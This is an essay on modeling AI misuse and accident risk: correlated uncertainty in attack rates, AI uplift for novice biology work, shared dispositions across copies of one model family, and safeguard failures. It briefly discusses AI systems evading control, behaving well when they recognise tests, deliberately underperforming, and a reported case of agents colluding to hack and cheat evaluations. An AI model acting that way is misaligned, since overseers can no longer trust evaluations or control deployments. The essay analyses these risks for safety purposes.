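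Suppose the experts agree that a certain kind of attack causes $10 billion in damage and happens once every ten years on average. The expected damage is then $1 billion a year in every run. The probability of damage above $5 billion next year is about 9.5%, the chance of at least one attack, but a reader who saw only the expected damage might conclude that such a loss is impossible. An inner loop that simulated the attacks would produce the 9.5% figure. Murray and colleagues list a two-loop simulation as a possible extension and say they left it out to keep the first version simple.

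### Attack attempts and success per attempt

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Modeling each kind requires an estimate of how many attempts attackers make in a year.

Suppose experts think that attackers of one type together average either 20 or 180 attempts a year, with even odds. The expected number of attempts is 100, but because all twelve months share the same unknown rate, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 81. If the rate were known to be 100, the standard deviation would be 10.

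A security company with good logs could quickly tell which rate is right, since it would expect one or two attempts a month at the low rate and 15 at the high one. For biological weapons, the lack of attacks in recent years mostly just sets an upper limit on the rate. In either field, a new AI system could change the rate for every group at once, making last year's records a poor guide to next year.

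AI could affect several inputs together. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, and AI is equally likely to change nothing or to triple both numbers. The mean is then five successful attacks a year, because there is one if AI changes nothing and nine if it triples both. Multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average success rate (2%) gives only four, so in this case ignoring the inputs' shared dependence on AI understates even the mean.

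Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the inputs in a run from the same expert, so an expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot can influence every input in that run. But they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although they expect more people to attack if attacks succeed more often.

Their experts estimate success per attempt as an average over attempts that differ in the attacker's skill and the target's defenses. In the ransom scenario without AI, the initial estimate for running malicious code on a small company's computers was 50%, with an interval of 20% to 90%. That interval expresses doubt about the average, not the difference between well-defended and badly defended companies. The owner of one company faces the same choice as the engineer with one old weld, because her company's defenses are fixed and she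 can pay someone to test them.

An attacker's skill affects every step of an attack. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps with probability 0.9, while the rest succeed with probability 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true probability of completing both steps is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. Murray and colleagues avoid this error in principle by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Here, an attacker who has completed the first step is probably skilled and has an 82% chance of completing the second, so the probability of completing both is 0.5 × 0.82, or 0.41. The method works only if the experts remember that most of the weaker attackers have dropped out before the later steps.

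### The uplift AI gives attackers

Uplift is how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured it for beginners doing laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters (77 people).

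Three core tasks modeled the essential steps. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

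A risk model usually needs the uplift for a whole attack. The same statistical model put the uplift for completing the three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. An analyst who instead assumed an uplift of 1.42 for each task and multiplied the three would get about 2.9. The 1.32 estimate still doesn't cover a whole attack, because the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

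Attackers who use the same AI model share its average uplift, so an error in that average does not cancel out across many attackers. If the true average were 2.6 instead of 1.4, the expected number of successful attacks would be almost twice as high.

The label matters to a regulator who plans for the top of the interval. Hong and colleagues calculated the interval for a hypothetical new task and new participants, so it probably reflects real differences between tasks as well as ignorance of the average effect. Moving these differences to the inner loop would narrow the epistemic range, and the regulator would then plan for a smaller uplift.

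A larger trial with the same AI models and tasks would show more precisely how much those models help beginners. If the interval were wide only because the trial had too few participants, a trial with four times as many would narrow it to roughly 1.0 to 1.9, assuming the central estimate stayed about the same. To the extent that the width comes from differences between tasks, the researchers would have to test more tasks. They would also need a different trial to learn what practiced users could do, because the participants in this one had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyze.

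Only a trial with newer AI models can show how much those models help. In Young's terms, this uncertainty is mechanism-reducible, because removing it takes data from a different source. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from the trial of the mid-2025 models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32. Suppose an analyst's uncertainty about the change in uplift from those models to next year's is independent of this and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Her total uncertainty about next year's uplift is then about 0.59. An endless trial of the mid-2025 models would reduce it only to 0.50, but it would fall to zero with an endless trial of next year's models.

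A developer may not have time for such a trial. The participants in this one finished in August 2025, but the results did not appear until February 2026. Murray and colleagues rely on benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, partly because uplift studies are expensive and quickly go out of date. But Hong and colleagues point out that leading AI models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, and that these results may overstate the models' usefulness in a laboratory. Anyone who estimates uplift from benchmark scores may make the same error for every AI model she assesses.

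### Twenty deployments of one model family

An AI system has a dangerous disposition if it tends to act harmfully in some circumstances, for instance by evading human control when it gets the opportunity. This input describes a model family, meaning the copies and close variants from one training process.

Training an AI model uses random numbers, so an analyst could classify uncertainty about the result as aleatory before training and epistemic afterwards, as with a coin toss. Either way, copies of the model share whatever disposition the training produced.

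Suppose a developer plans 20 deployments of one model family, each with a 10% probability of disaster. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If one unknown fact about the family determines every outcome, that probability is 10%, because either all 20 deployments end in disaster or none does.

The truth could easily lie between these extremes. There might be a 20% chance that the family is dangerous, in which case each deployment has an independent 50% chance of disaster, and no chance of disaster if the family is safe. Or the unknown fact might only determine whether each deployment's probability of disaster is 2% or 18%, like the accident rate of the two-rate plant.

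| What the deployments share | At least one disaster in 20 | Next deployment, after one safe deployment | Next deployment, after one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 10% | 10% |
| An unknown rate, 2% or 18% at even odds | 66% | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| A 20% chance of a dangerous family | 20% | 5.6% | 50% |
| One fact that decides everything | 10% | 0% | 100% |

In every row, the expected number of disasters is two. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence therefore overstates the probability of at least one disaster but greatly understates the probability that many deployments fail together.

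Evidence can favor one row over another. Twenty consecutive safe deployments have a 12% probability in the first row and a 90% probability in the last, so they would favor the last row by about seven to one. But this assumes that the deployments are similar. If the disposition appears only when an AI system controls something important, years of safe use as a shopping assistant would reveal little about it.

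The developer could also use two model families for ten deployments each. Suppose each family has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that makes all its deployments fail. Using two families instead of one raises the probability of at least one failure from 10% to 19%, but lowers the probability that all 20 fail from 10% to 1%. Two families are better if society can recover from ten failures but not from 20, while one is better if a single failure would be as bad as 20.

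Safety tests have a similar problem. For the third row of the table, suppose a test catches a dangerous family 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A family that passes still has about a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. If the test's misses are independent, passing three times lowers this to 0.2%. If the test misses a dangerous family because the AI recognizes the test and behaves well, the chance stays at 4.8% after two more passes. Murray and colleagues expect the same difficulty with measurements of AI capabilities. If a system deliberately underperforms, or its testers don't try hard enough, analysts will underestimate the risk in every scenario. They think the probability of such an error could outweigh every other input.

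There is already some evidence against assuming that copies fail independently. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* examined how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. An analyst who had given each agent an independent 1% chance of joining would have expected about 12 to join. She could reply that each agent's chance was actually 58%, but then all the agents shared a rate that she had badly misjudged.

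However, the agents coordinated on a message board, so the incident can't show how alike they would have been without contact. Communication and a common disposition need different remedies, because developers can stop the copies from communicating by isolating them, but that would not remove a disposition they all have.

### Failure of safeguards

Safeguards include filters that refuse dangerous requests and monitors that watch what an AI system does. Their failure rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per attacker. If hired testers find that 1% of attempts get past a filter, an attacker who can try 100 unrelated methods has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. If the 100 attempts are all variations on one method and succeed or fail together, the chance could be as low as 1%.

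Developers often want several layers of safeguards, like the two valves in a reactor. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss only 1% if their failures were independent. But some attacks may be hard for both to detect. Suppose each safeguard misses 55% of the hardest tenth of attacks and 5% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but the probability that both miss an attack is

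0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 0.033

or more than three times the figure for independent safeguards. Most analysts would call the difficulty of the next attack aleatory, but, like stormy weather, it affects both safeguards at once. If both safeguards use the same AI model, they may have other blind spots in common as well.

Developers can test safeguards on the same attacks before release and count how often both fail, which makes this one of the easier inputs to study. The results may not last, because attackers look for weaknesses that the testers missed. Once somebody publishes a method, everyone can use it until the developer fixes the problem. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may itself find and exploit previously unknown failure modes. The test attacks and the later attempts are then not exchangeable, and a failure rate from the tests could be much too low.

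### Severity

The last input is the damage from one successful attack or accident. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cost $1 million and 1% cost $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, and $10 million of that comes from the rare expensive attacks.

This makes records less useful than they seem. A list of 50 past attacks has about a 61% chance of containing no expensive one. An analyst who averaged the losses in such a list would get $1 million, one-eleventh of the true average, and she would see no sign of the error because the losses would all be identical.

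Murray and colleagues ask their experts about average values, so the ranges they collect do not describe how much the damage varies from attack to attack. They say this probably understates the total risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modeling extreme losses separately. An insurer that can survive many $1 million losses but not a single $1 billion loss needs to know the aleatory variation in losses, even if the estimated average is correct.

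Broad bands avoid some of this false precision, but multiplying them widens the uncertainty. If the probability of an accident is between 0.1% and 1%, and its cost is between $1 billion and $10 billion, the expected damage could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. The bands also don't show whether a wide range reflects disagreement about the average cost or real differences between accidents, so the analyst has to say which separately.

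### Labels without accident records

A skeptic could object that classifying these inputs is guesswork, because AI has caused no catastrophes from which to estimate rates. The cyberattack study partly supports this view. Nine experts estimated the inputs for one scenario, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also varied more as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

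A model can also omit relevant factors. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that these missing factors do not widen the model's error bars. If nobody has thought of a certain kind of attack, it is in neither the outer loop nor the inner one.

But some answers to the four questions don't depend on accident records. Developers know which deployments run copies of the same model, even if they don't know how similarly the copies will behave. Experts' estimates need not be arbitrary either. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert a scenario with 12 probabilities, three of which they had replaced with false values. They had warned him that some values might be false, and he objected to all three false ones. The test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past attacks, so it is weak evidence about experts' estimates for biological weapons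 or the loss of human control.

The objection is strongest for decisions that depend on a percentile. A regulator might let a developer release an AI system only if the developer is 95% confident that the risk is below some limit. That confidence would depend on how the developer divided the uncertainty, with few records to check it against. Very low limits are even harder to verify. Murray and colleagues mention the US aviation rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An analyst would need about 3 billion independent hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence from experience alone. A billion conversations with copies of one AI model might provide much less evidence than a billion independent trials, because the copies could all share a flaw that no conversation has yet triggered.

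The objection matters less when every plausible answer would lead to the same decision. If the developer would cancel the 20 deployments at a 10% probability of disaster, it would also cancel them at 88%. If it would accept 10% but not 88%, the analyst can at least report that the decision depends on what the deployments share, which the developer can then try to find out.

### When one overall probability is enough

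One overall probability of disaster is enough for a single choice about one deployment with no chance to learn more, as with the $4 million safeguard. The probability of at least one disaster may also be enough for deciding whether to launch all 20 deployments at once, if one disaster would be as bad as 20. But the analyst has to judge what the deployments share before calculating that probability.

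A single probability of disaster is not enough to decide whether to deploy if the developer can stop partway through a series of deployments. Suppose each deployment earns 1, a disaster costs 15, and the probability of a disaster is 10% for each deployment. The expected result of a single deployment is 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.5. If the deployments are independent, the developer should make none of them, because a safe deployment gives no information about the next.

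If a single fact determines whether all 20 deployments are safe, the developer should try one and continue only if it is safe. There is a 90% chance that the first is safe, in which case the other 19 are too, so this plan has an expected value of −0.5 + 0.9 × 19 = 16.6. In the case with a 20% chance of a dangerous family, deploying until the first disaster and then stopping has an expected value of about 13.4. The first deployment has a 10% chance of disaster in all three cases.

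This kind of trial makes sense only if people can survive and recover from the first disaster. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 15, the first deployment would have an expected loss of 99, far more than the other 19 deployments could gain. The developer could then reject the deployment from the 10% probability alone, unless it could test the model family without risking the disaster.
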